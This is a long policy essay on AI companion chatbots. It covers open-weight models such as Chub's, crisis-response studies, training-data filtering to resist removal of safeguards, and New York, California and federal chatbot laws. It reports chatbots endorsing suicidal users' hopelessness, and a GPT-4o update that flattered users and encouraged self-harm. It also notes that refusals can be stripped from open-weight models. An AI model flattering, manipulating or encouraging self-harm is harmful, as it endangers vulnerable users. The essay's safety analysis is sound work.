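Poor privacy extends beyond one-person sites. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation reviewed 11 romantic chatbots for *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* and gave all of them a privacy warning.

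### How Llama 2 gave Chub its own chat service

Companion sites have used open-weight models since 2023. Chub, short for Character Hub, opened that March as a catalogue of user-written characters. Its founder, who goes by Lore, had objected to Character.AI's limits on what characters could discuss. In July, Chub launched a paid chat service on Meta's new Llama 2, according to Weiss and Sternlicht's *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (2024). By January 2024, Lore said the site was earning more than $1 million a year.

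Before Llama, many uncensored chatbots relied on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could cut them off. With Llama 2, Chub could choose its own rules. It allowed sexual role play with child characters, which Meta's terms prohibited. A Meta spokesperson told Weiss and Sternlicht that the company could revoke licences, but gave no example of Meta acting against a violator. The founders of seven other services said they used or had used Meta's models.

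Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later asked Chub and three competitors how they protected children between July and September 2025. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that all of Chub's models were "community fine-tuned", meaning that members of an open platform had trained existing models further and shared the results. Chub had no dedicated safety staff, and it didn't check what its models wrote or screen users' messages for signs of self-harm. When Australian users searched for some characters, Chub displayed a notice that the law restricted those characters, followed by "Please use a VPN".

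Character.AI also used community fine-tuned models, which made up about 15 per cent of its total. But it reported running classifiers on the output of all its models, and had 37 people working on safety. The two companies differed mostly in what they had built around the models, though eSafety did not test their answers.

A regulator can question the operator of a site like Chub, but a model running on someone's laptop has no site operator to question. Chub has since withdrawn from Australia, which eSafety considers a positive development given the gaps it had found.

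### Whether large providers' protections work

To protect young or distressed users, a large provider can refer someone in crisis to a helpline, watch for signs of risk, give parents some control, and correct the product after something goes wrong. The evidence for these measures varies widely.

The best comparison of crisis responses is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore of 960 conversations with six public products. A language model played users who were having suicidal thoughts or had begun to plan suicide, including teenagers, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each conversation had 20 turns, and another model marked the chatbot's harmful and protective responses.

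The general-purpose chatbots scored 82.9 per cent for referring users to crisis help, and the companion apps scored 5.4 per cent. The table shows the share of conversations in which the researchers' system counted at least five harmful responses, such as endorsing a user's hopelessness or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful responses |
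|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |

Detecting a risk did not guarantee a safe answer. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85 per cent of conversations but still has one of the worst figures in the table. A provider that advertises risk detection therefore also needs to show that its model answers safely.

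The study used simulated users, and an OpenAI model graded the chatbots, including an OpenAI product. It scored the chatbots' own messages, so it may have missed help notices that an app displayed outside the chat. Character.AI told eSafety that it directs users to support when their messages match a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the gap between 5 and 83 per cent. Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) also found weak guardrails in conversations with five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI.

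There is much less evidence that parental controls work. Before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s, it reported offering controls and "parental insights" in its version for them, but eSafety didn't measure whether either helped. OpenAI's alerts to parents could matter a great deal in an emergency. To judge them, outsiders would need to know how many emergencies the system misses and how often parents respond in time.

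A company can correct a hosted model for every user after an incident, but only once somebody has noticed the fault. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's larger open-weight model, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not take those copies back if they had a similar fault.

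The GPT-4o case also counts slightly in favour of local models. OpenAI introduced the fault in an update to its hosted product, whereas self-hosters decide when to install a new version.

### What remains when the companion is on a laptop

A companion character is mostly a text description of its personality and its relationship to the user, written by the user or the site. The model uses this description to generate replies in character. Free programs let people use such descriptions with a self-hosted model, so a local companion can behave much like one on a website.

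How safely a companion behaves depends heavily on the model behind it. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed and five open models as companions. Each model received a character description and the conversation so far, which is closer to a home setup than to a finished product with its own safeguards. Another model played the user and pushed for harmful behaviour, including manipulation, control and encouragement of self-harm.

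The safest closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved unsafely in an average of 3.8 per cent of conversations, and the safest open one, MiMo V2.6 Pro, in 7.0 per cent. The worst results were also similar, at 40.6 per cent for a closed model and 43.2 per cent for an open one. Open weights therefore don't by themselves make a companion unsafe, but a parent can't assume that a well-known model is safe.

A quick trial won't show whether a model is safe. Across the ten models, the unsafe share rose from 9.8 per cent after one exchange to 28.1 per cent after seven. Of the seven-exchange conversations that went wrong, about five in six did so only after the first reply. Real companion chats can last for months, and nobody has tested a home model for anywhere near that long.

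None of the general-purpose chatbots in the Singapore study was a downloaded model, and Liao, Lim and colleagues could not tell whether a product's behaviour came from its training, its instructions or other controls. A downloaded model may well suggest a helpline because its developer trained it to, but it is unknown how often it would do so compared with the 82.9 per cent for hosted chatbots.

### What a parent, school or app maker could rebuild

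The simplest protection to rebuild is a helpline message. The maker of a local chat app could show one whenever certain words appear, even without an internet connection. A parent could also add an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to show one, although a model doesn't always follow its instructions.

A user can also filter the model's answers. Liao, Li and colleagues trained a guard model with eight billion weights to detect harmful replies from companions. At 4 bits per weight, it would need about 4 GB of memory. The guard and a nine-billion-weight chat model would together need 8.5 GB, plus memory for the conversations, which is feasible on a laptop with 16 GB. The companion would answer more slowly because the guard would have to check every reply.

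The guard model still makes many mistakes. It correctly classified 73.5 per cent of the replies in the researchers' own test. They then tried it on real conversations from the dataset in *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), where it scored 59 on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. The model it was built from scored 30, but 59 is still too low to rely on the guard model alone. The researchers warn against using it in place of professional judgement in a mental-health crisis.

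| Protection | Who could rebuild it locally | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | An app maker or parent | Keeping the contact details current |
| Filter on answers | An app maker or school | Dealing with false alarms and missed harms |
| Time limits and saved chats | A parent who controls the device | Reading the chats and noticing a change |
| Alert to an adult | An app maker or school | Answering the alert |
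| Correction after an incident | The model's developer, by publishing a new version | Hearing about the fault and installing the new version |
| Spotting a fault across many users | Nobody with a single computer | Staff who can compare reports from many users |

A parent can read a teenager's saved conversations with a model on a home computer, which ChatGPT doesn't allow even when the parent's account is linked to the teenager's. But a teenager with administrator rights can delete the history or install a different app. A school can supervise use more easily because it can run one model on a server it controls and assign staff to handle alerts. It then has to decide who may read students' chats.

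An adult who lives alone could install every automatic protection in the table and still have nobody to respond to an alert. A hosted service may protect that person better, but only if the operator acts on what the service detects. Campo had access to Seewa's chats, for example, but that did not make Seewa a crisis service.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

People with enough skill can remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make this difficult. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that last longer, such as filtering the training text, which OpenAI did for its open models.

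In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. A keyword search flagged fewer than 10 per cent of documents. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones were removed. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

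The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of the removed subject and about as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach the subject back, the filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Larger models may benefit more from data filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The effect grew with model size, and for the largest models, filtering made learning about medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient.

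O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. None of their defences withstood a combination of attacks. Their models were small and weak by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous ability. Results elsewhere are mixed, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight models.

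Filtering a model's training text seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour, which is its most serious limit for companions. The precise facts a model needs to explain a laboratory technique appear in a small part of its training text, but it needs no rare facts to flatter a lonely person or discourage them from seeing friends. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist modification better than unfiltered ones, and they suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

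So the most durable safeguard available is much better suited to guarding against biological weapons than against a manipulative companion. Protection from such a companion will have to come mainly from the choice of model, the software around it and other people.

### The case for adults using a model that nobody monitors

Most adults who discuss sensitive subjects with a chatbot are not in danger, and they may speak more freely if no company keeps a copy of the conversation. Seewa promised its users privacy, but the promise turned out to be false. People who run a model locally don't need such a promise, because they can disconnect the computer from the internet.

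Adults also disagree with providers about what a companion should say. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of companion users, found conditional support for guardrails. One participant, whose view was typical of many, accepted intervention in cases of suicide or paedophilia but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". The study also found that users had to cope with the emotional effects when platforms changed or retired a model. Someone who has a copy of the weights can keep the same companion as long as they have a computer that can run it.

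Researchers have their own reasons for running open-weight models. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights seriously, say the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. A provider's safeguards can interfere with such research. Liao, Li and colleagues used Google's hosted Gemini to play the user in their tests, and had to leave out conversations cut short by its safety filter, which a self-hosted model would not have had.

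A wider argument for open weights is that if a few companies run every capable model, their rules on politics, sex or medicine apply to nearly everyone, including in countries where those rules make little sense. Open weights let people choose different rules without a company's permission.

Private use is still subject to the law. Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies, told Weiss and Sternlicht in 2024 that it would be hard to impose liability on someone acting out fantasies on a home computer with no real people involved. He was giving an American view of role play that included child characters. In Australia, eSafety notes that the legal definition of child sexual exploitation material covers text and AI-generated material.

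The strongest objection is that adults can be vulnerable too. In the Singapore study, the highest count of harmful responses came when a Character.AI character talked to the simulated elderly widow, not to a teenager. An age limit would not protect a widow like her, and if she ran the model on a home computer, nobody else would see the conversation.

But that conversation took place on a hosted service, whose operator could have monitored it. Monitoring helps only when it leads to a better response, and many companion services haven't shown that theirs does. For most adults, the privacy of a local model seems worth losing that monitoring. App makers could reduce the risk to everyone else by including a helpline message that is on by default, works offline and sends no reports to anyone.

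## New York's chatbot law and whom such laws bind

The safety of a companion chatbot depends heavily on the people who build the software around the model, and American states have begun to regulate some of them. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is among the strictest. From 1 January 2027 it applies to anyone who provides a chatbot to a user in the state, and it does not exempt open-source software or models that run on a home computer. California's new law and the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, do not exempt them either.

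Still, none of the three applies to people who run a model only for themselves, because all three regulate supplying a chatbot, not using one. It is harder to say whether they cover people in between, such as the maker of a free chat program or a parent who sets up a model for a child.

### Whom New York calls an operator

The final text of the law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), places its duties on an operator, meaning any person or business "who provides a covered AI companion to a user". The definition includes individuals, sets no minimum size and doesn't require the operator to charge money, so a one-person companion site such as Seewa AI would count if it had users in New York.

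The law defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which includes ChatGPT as well as chatbots that play a girlfriend. It exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, or solely for research, technical assistance or efficiency improvements, as long as they can't respond on other topics. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an open-ended tutor isn't exempt just because a student uses it for homework.

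### The twelve restricted features

The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot has one of them if it does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them;
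4. flatters the user;
5. brings up the user's emotions without a prompt;
6. uses health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago;
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the state's attorney general specifies in regulations;
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
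10. encourages the user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help;
11. puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails;
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

Few people would defend offering a child the ninth, tenth or twelfth feature. Several others cover things ordinary assistants do all the time. An AI maths tutor would seem to have the sixth feature if a pupil told it on Monday that exams made her anxious and it took this into account on Tuesday. According to Popular AI, an earlier draft restricted flattery only where it took priority over the user's safety, but the final version dropped this condition. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior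 begins".

### Removing the features or checking ages

An operator can remove the twelve features for everyone in New York or offer them only to adults. To offer them, it must not actually know that the user is under 18, and it must have used an approved method to establish that the user is not. An operator that avoids asking about age might meet the first condition but would fail the second.

The attorney general can write detailed rules for age checks, and rules under the state's law on addictive social media feeds can also apply. Until such rules are in effect, the operator must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. The operator can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

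The operator must also offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. LaCasse describes this as a requirement for a method without government ID, but the wording is less strict. It would seem to be enough for an outside company to inspect a passport and tell the operator only that the user is an adult.

The operator can use age data only for the age check and must delete the data immediately afterward, unless another law requires the operator to keep them. That looks stricter than the current arrangement for ChatGPT's age checks, under which Persona can keep images for up to seven days.

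Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticized an earlier version for letting individuals sue and win punitive damages, and the final text has no such provision. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Destroying an algorithm could hurt a company far more than a fine, but it would achieve little if the public had already downloaded the weights.

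### California's limits and the GUARD Act's ban

California gives operators a different choice under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

Those protections switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications. They also limit users to one hour per session and two hours a day. Normally only a parent can change these settings. An operator that decides not to check ages can't change them for any user until it actually knows that the user is an adult, so the two-hour limit could apply to adults too.

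California is more lenient than New York about what the chatbot may say. Operators have to take "reasonable measures" to stop it from, for example, claiming to be conscious or expressing romantic interest in a child. They must also take such measures against flattery, but only if it is excessive and out of proportion to the context. An operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

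The GUARD Act would require companies to check ages for AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee replaced the entire text, and both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026).

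The original bill required an account and an age check for every chatbot. The amended version requires them only for an "AI companion", defined as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also shows affection, responds to emotional disclosures or presents itself as a lasting character. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the users proved they were adults, recheck them periodically and bar minors. Other chatbots would only have to disclose that they are AI and not licensed professionals.

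| | New York | California | GUARD Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Not passed |
| Whom it binds | Anyone who "provides a covered AI companion to a user" | Anyone who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user" | Anyone who "makes publicly available to end consumers" a chatbot |
| What minors may use | Chatbots without the twelve features | Companions with limits | Chatbots that are not companions |
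| If the operator doesn't check ages | Everyone loses the twelve features | Everyone gets the child protections | It may not offer companions |
| Highest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | The US attorney general, and states seeking court orders |

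The GUARD Act seems to have made no progress since the committee sent it to the full Senate on 11 May. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that another set of child-safety bills cleared a Senate committee on 5 August. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the set contains four bills, which cover chatbots among other things, and is expected to clash with a package the House has already passed.

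In November some senators hoped to pass online-safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. They had attached a measure by Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, but not the GUARD Act, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. If the GUARD Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

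### Six parties under three definitions

The table applies the three definitions to people who might be involved when someone uses an open-weight model. "Clear" means the wording plainly covers them, "arguable" means lawyers could reasonably disagree, and "outside" means the wording doesn't seem to cover them. These are readings of the text, not settled law, since neither state's law is in force yet.

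| Party | New York | California | GUARD Act | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes only weights | Outside | Outside | Outside | "system with a natural language interface" in both states; "software application" in the GUARD Act |
| Model hub that offers only files of weights | Outside | Outside | Outside | The same words |
| Maker of a desktop chat program | Arguable | Arguable | Clear if it includes a model, otherwise arguable | "provides"; "makes … available"; "software application" |
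| Company that hosts an open-weight model as a public companion chatbot | Clear | Clear | Clear | "to a user" in both states; "to end consumers" in the GUARD Act |
| Parent who sets up a model at home for a child | Arguable | Arguable | Outside | "any person"; "a person"; "publicly available" |
| Person who runs a model alone | Outside | Outside | Outside | "to a user" in both states; "publicly available" in the GUARD Act |

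Developers and hubs that publish only model weights don't seem to be operators under New York's law, because weights aren't a chatbot by themselves. The law defines an AI model as "a component of an information system", while an operator has to provide a whole system with an interface. A prosecutor could argue that the parts now fit together so easily that publishing one amounts to providing the chatbot. A single llama.cpp command, for instance, can download a model and run it. But that argument would make it hard to say who isn't an operator.

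The Senate committee also narrowed how the GUARD Act applies to developers. The original bill's criminal provisions covered anyone who would "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring the risk, that it might solicit sexual conduct from minors. The amended provisions apply only to those who make a chatbot publicly available. The new text prevents the attorney general from using regulations to extend the civil duties to AI development in general.

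Developers and hubs lose this protection if they also let the public chat with a model on their own sites. OpenAI, for example, is an operator in New York because of ChatGPT, not because of its open-weight models. A hub that only runs a chat demo someone else built would be a harder case.

In desktop programs such as LM Studio and Jan, the program supplies the interface and the user chooses the model. The makers of these programs could argue that they don't provide a finished AI system under New York's definition, because the system exists only once the user adds the weights. That argument is weaker if the program offers a menu of models and downloads one at a click, and weaker still if the program comes with a model.

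California's definition of a companion chatbot, quoted in *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), requires the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A program that saves a character and its memories would probably qualify, but one that starts afresh every time may not.

The GUARD Act is the most likely of the three to cover a desktop program, because it expressly includes software applications as well as online services. An ordinary chat program would have light duties, mainly notices that the chatbot is AI and gives no professional advice. If the program offered a lasting companion character, the maker would have to require accounts and check ages. That would add a sign-in page, which many people choose this software to avoid, though users of an open-source program could remove it.

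New York's rules would also be awkward for these makers, because a model's tendency to flatter comes mostly from its weights, which the makers didn't train and may not have chosen. They could add an age check or stop offering the program in New York, but they couldn't use a licence to make users responsible, because the law voids contract terms that shift an operator's liability to users.

**Companies that host open-weight models** are the most clearly covered. A companion site built on a downloaded model such as Llama has the same duties as one built on a model the company trained itself. The GUARD Act's phrase "end consumers" would probably exclude a company that rents a model only to other businesses, but not a business that turns that model into a public chatbot.

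Read literally, New York's law could cover a mother who sets up a model on the family computer for her son, because she is a person providing a chatbot to a user in New York. An age check wouldn't help her, since she already knows his age. She would have to ensure that the model never praised him too warmly or used what he had told it the week before.

A court would probably try to avoid that result. The law is part of New York's General Business Law and mentions an operator's "products or services", which suggests that legislators had businesses in mind. The attorney general also seems unlikely to sue over a family computer, but the text doesn't exempt households.

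California's text gives parents a better argument that they aren't operators. It distinguishes parents from operators throughout, and it requires an operator to publish its child-safety policy on its website, which makes little sense for a family. But the legislature exempted employers and colleges, and could have exempted homes too. The problem doesn't arise under the GUARD Act, because a model on a family computer isn't publicly available. The original bill covered anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to individuals, which might have included a parent.

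New York's wording protects people who run a model only for themselves in two ways. They don't provide the chatbot to anyone else, and the law's definition of a protected user excludes anyone who is "acting as an operator". Even if a court decided that someone was their own operator, that person would not be a protected user. Popular AI also reads the law as not expressly banning private local use, though it warns that someone who offers a self-hosted companion to the public may become an operator.

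The result is the same for a 16-year-old. None of the three texts punishes minors for using a companion, whether they download a model or lie to a website about their age. Suppliers must keep minors out, and a teenager who assembles the software alone may have no supplier whom the law covers.

### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* decided

Age checks also restrict adults, so opponents can challenge these laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The most important precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. A trade association for the pornography industry had challenged a Texas law that requires age checks on commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

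The case depended on how strictly courts should examine such a law. Strict scrutiny requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible, which states rarely manage. Intermediate scrutiny requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

The majority chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law. It reasoned that states may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that this power includes asking people to prove their age. Adults keep their right to see the material, and the majority considered the burden of showing ID only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that strict scrutiny should apply because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on the speech's content. She accepted that Texas might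 meet that standard.

This reasoning supports keeping sexually explicit chatbots away from minors, who have no right to obscene material. It offers much less support for the rest of New York's list, because minors generally do have a right to hear opinions and compliments. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. A chatbot company could argue that a ban on expressing opinions to teenagers resembles the video game law more than the Texas one.

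New York could answer that it is regulating a product's design, not the ideas it expresses. That argument seems fairly strong for the memory rule, which governs how a company uses personal information, and for the rule against deceiving minors about what they are talking to. It seems weakest for the ban on personal opinions. *Paxton* also didn't decide whether a chatbot's answers count as speech, or whose speech they would be.

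A challenger could also argue that terms such as "flattery" are too vague for operators to know what to avoid. A court that agreed might strike down only the rule on flattery and leave the rules on self-harm and sexual content in force, because New York's law requires courts to preserve whatever remains valid.

This litigation would do little for people who run models alone, because the laws don't regulate them. It matters more to adults deciding whether to leave a hosted service, since a court could free them from the age check they object to.

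### Whether compliance favours the largest companies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that the GUARD Act would drive out smaller developers that can't absorb the legal risk and compliance costs, leaving the largest companies even more dominant. EFF also warns that the Act's vague definitions and high penalties would lead companies to block all minors instead of working out which features are lawful.

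EFF wrote before the committee replaced the bill's text, so some of its examples no longer fit. It feared that a homework helper would have to demand ID because it said "good question". Under the amended bill, a helper would have to check ages only if it simulated a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. Companies could also rely on age information that a user's operating system or app store had already established from an ID, which should be cheaper than examining documents themselves. But the amendment raised the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation and includes no exemption for small companies.

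The state laws also cost small services more per user, because many of the costs are about the same however many users a service has. Suppose legal advice and an age-check contract cost a companion site $60,000 a year. That would be 60 cents per user for a site with 100,000 users, but $150 per user for a site with 400, about as many as Seewa AI had. In New York, a site with 400 users in the state could also owe up to $10 million in penalties if a court counted each user as one violation.

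Differences between state laws make compliance even more expensive. LaCasse counts 12 states with some kind of chatbot safety law, and ITIF warns that such a patchwork could complicate compliance without giving children meaningful protection. A large company can employ people to keep track of these laws, but a developer working alone can't.

California's legislators heard the same complaint from the American Innovators Network, which argued, according to an Assembly analysis, that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The enacted law partly addresses it. Companion operators that admit children must commission independent safety audits, starting in 2029 for existing chatbots, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. New York offers small operators no comparable relief. In California, the exempt operators must still check ages or protect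 everyone, and if they admit children they must also assess risks and provide parental controls.

The sponsors' public replies are mostly about harm to children and don't directly answer the point about small developers. At the committee vote, Hawley said that "no amount of profit justifies" the destruction of families, according to Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state Assembly, acknowledged strong opposition from technology and business groups. He answered that legislators had to regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like that of the teenager Adam Raine, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). In *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the three legislators who wrote California's law also call it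 necessary to keep children safe.

They could reply more convincingly that small companion services aren't necessarily safer than large ones, as Chub and Seewa AI showed. A California Legislature analysis describes the market as several leading companies and "thousands of knockoffs". A law that exempted every small operator would leave out many of the services that most need rules, and users whom the large companies turned away could move to those services.

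EFF is probably right that compliance costs will favour large companies, but that is a stronger argument for lowering those costs than for leaving small companion sites unregulated. Free age signals from devices would help, as would standard risk assessments that a single developer could complete.

Makers of free desktop programs may have no revenue to pay for compliance, can't see how people use their software, and don't know whether they are operators under New York's new law. The attorney general can write regulations under that law and could use them to specify that publishing a chat program without hosting it does not make someone an operator. Until then, a cautious volunteer might leave companion characters out of the program, even though adults can lawfully use them.

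## California's age signal for devices and Australia's rules for model hubs

New York's chatbot law doesn't cover people who run a model only for themselves, because nobody provides them with a chatbot. But they still need an operating system, a program to run the model and somewhere to download the weights. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, places duties on operating systems, app stores and app developers. An Australian standard, in force since December 2024, places duties on model hubs. These rules can affect someone who sets up a device, installs an app or downloads a model, but they have very little effect on a model already on a disk.

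### From a birth date to an age bracket

Governor Newsom signed the California Act, AB 1043, on 13 October 2025. On 10 September 2026 he signed AB 1856, which amended the Act before it took effect. The amended text is on GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site, under *AB 1856* (2026). According to Alajaji's *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (2026), the Act was still due to start on 1 January as of late November.

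The Act works in five steps:

1. When somebody sets up an account on a new device, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's main user. An adult or the child's parent or guardian is supposed to answer.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. An app store requests the bracket from the operating system and passes it to any developer that asks for it.
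4. An app's developer must request the bracket, from the store or the operating system, when a user downloads the app and opens it.
5. The developer must use the bracket to comply with any other law that depends on the user's age.

Nobody has to show an identity document or their face, and apps receive only the user's age bracket. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the system mainly as something parents set up for a child who is the main user of a device.

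A developer who receives the age bracket legally counts as actually knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it. That knowledge can affect the developer's duties under other child-safety laws, though the bracket doesn't block any app by itself. If the developer has its own clear and convincing information that the user is a different age, it must rely on that information instead. OpenAI, for example, may have to decide when its own age prediction is strong enough to override the age a parent typed into a laptop.

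Suppose a mother buys a laptop in August 2027 and sets it up for her 14-year-old son, entering his birth date. When he installs a chat app from the laptop's app store and first opens it, the developer learns that the user is 13 to 15. If the app offers a lasting companion character and its developer counts as an operator under Adam's Law, the developer must give him that law's protections for children. If the mother had set up the laptop for herself, the app would have received "18 and over", and she would have noticed nothing after the age question during setup.

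Before 1 July 2027, operating systems must let people enter an age on devices set up before 2027. Developers must also request an age bracket by that deadline for apps that users already have, if the app was last updated in 2026 or later.

Only California's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A developer that negligently failed to request the bracket for 2,000 children could therefore owe $5 million. Companies that try in good faith to comply aren't liable for a wrong bracket. The original text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), gave this protection only to operating systems and app stores, and the amendment extended it to developers.

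### How open-source developers won an exemption

The original Act covered anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system on a general-purpose computer. That included Apple, Microsoft, and the volunteers who develop many versions of Linux, an open-source operating system.

In a letter to legislators in May 2026, EFF (2026) explained why the duties were a poor fit for volunteers. Open-source projects often have little or no revenue and no lawyers, so they cannot afford the engineering work or the fines. Most open-source operating systems have no central account system, and people download them without logging in. Some projects deliberately collect no personal information and would have had to rebuild their software to start collecting it.

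EFF's letter also mentioned a project that had responded by blocking all Californians. The project was apparently MidnightBSD, a small open-source operating system, although Gadget Review's *California's Age Verification Hits A Speed Bump* describes only a threat to block them.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the original Act, introduced the amending bill in February 2026 after complaints from Linux developers and EFF, according to CyberInsider (2026). CalMatters' record of the drafts shows that an early version would have extended the age signal to web browsers and websites. Legislators later dropped browsers and websites and added an exemption for open-source operating systems, and EFF then withdrew its opposition. The Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 26 August, and the Assembly agreed 69–0 the next day.

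Under the exemption, someone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software" is not an operating system provider. Tom's Hardware expected this to exempt most mainstream versions of Linux, including Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu. It is less certain that the exemption covers Valve's SteamOS, a version of Linux for gaming devices. Linux Pro Magazine's *California May Exempt Linux from Its Age-Verification Law* pointed out before the final vote that SteamOS comes with a proprietary store.

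The exemption mentions applications, but it appears only in the definition of an operating system provider. The definitions of a developer and an app store have no similar exemption, so an open-source chat program doesn't seem to be exempt from a developer's duties just because its code is open.

### What this means for four kinds of software

The clearest case is a chat program from an app store. Its developer must request the user's age bracket even if the model runs entirely on the device. This doesn't have to compromise privacy, because the app can get the bracket directly from the operating system and keep it on the device. The Act might then treat the developer as knowing the ages of users it has no record of, though the developer could argue that it never received the bracket itself.

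**A program from its maker's own website** seems to be outside the Act. After the amendment, a developer is someone who owns an application, or controls its hosting, "in a covered application store". Such a store has to distribute software from third-party developers, and a website that offers only its owner's program doesn't. The position is less clear if the maker also offers the program in an app store, because the maker would then be a developer, and the duty to request an age bracket doesn't distinguish between copies from the store and those from the website.

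The amendment also prohibits anyone from requesting an age bracket unless a law requires it. This protects privacy by preventing companies from collecting ages out of curiosity. But it may also prevent a volunteer who offers a program only through a website from using the bracket as a free age check, unless the volunteer can show that another law, such as Adam's Law, requires the request.

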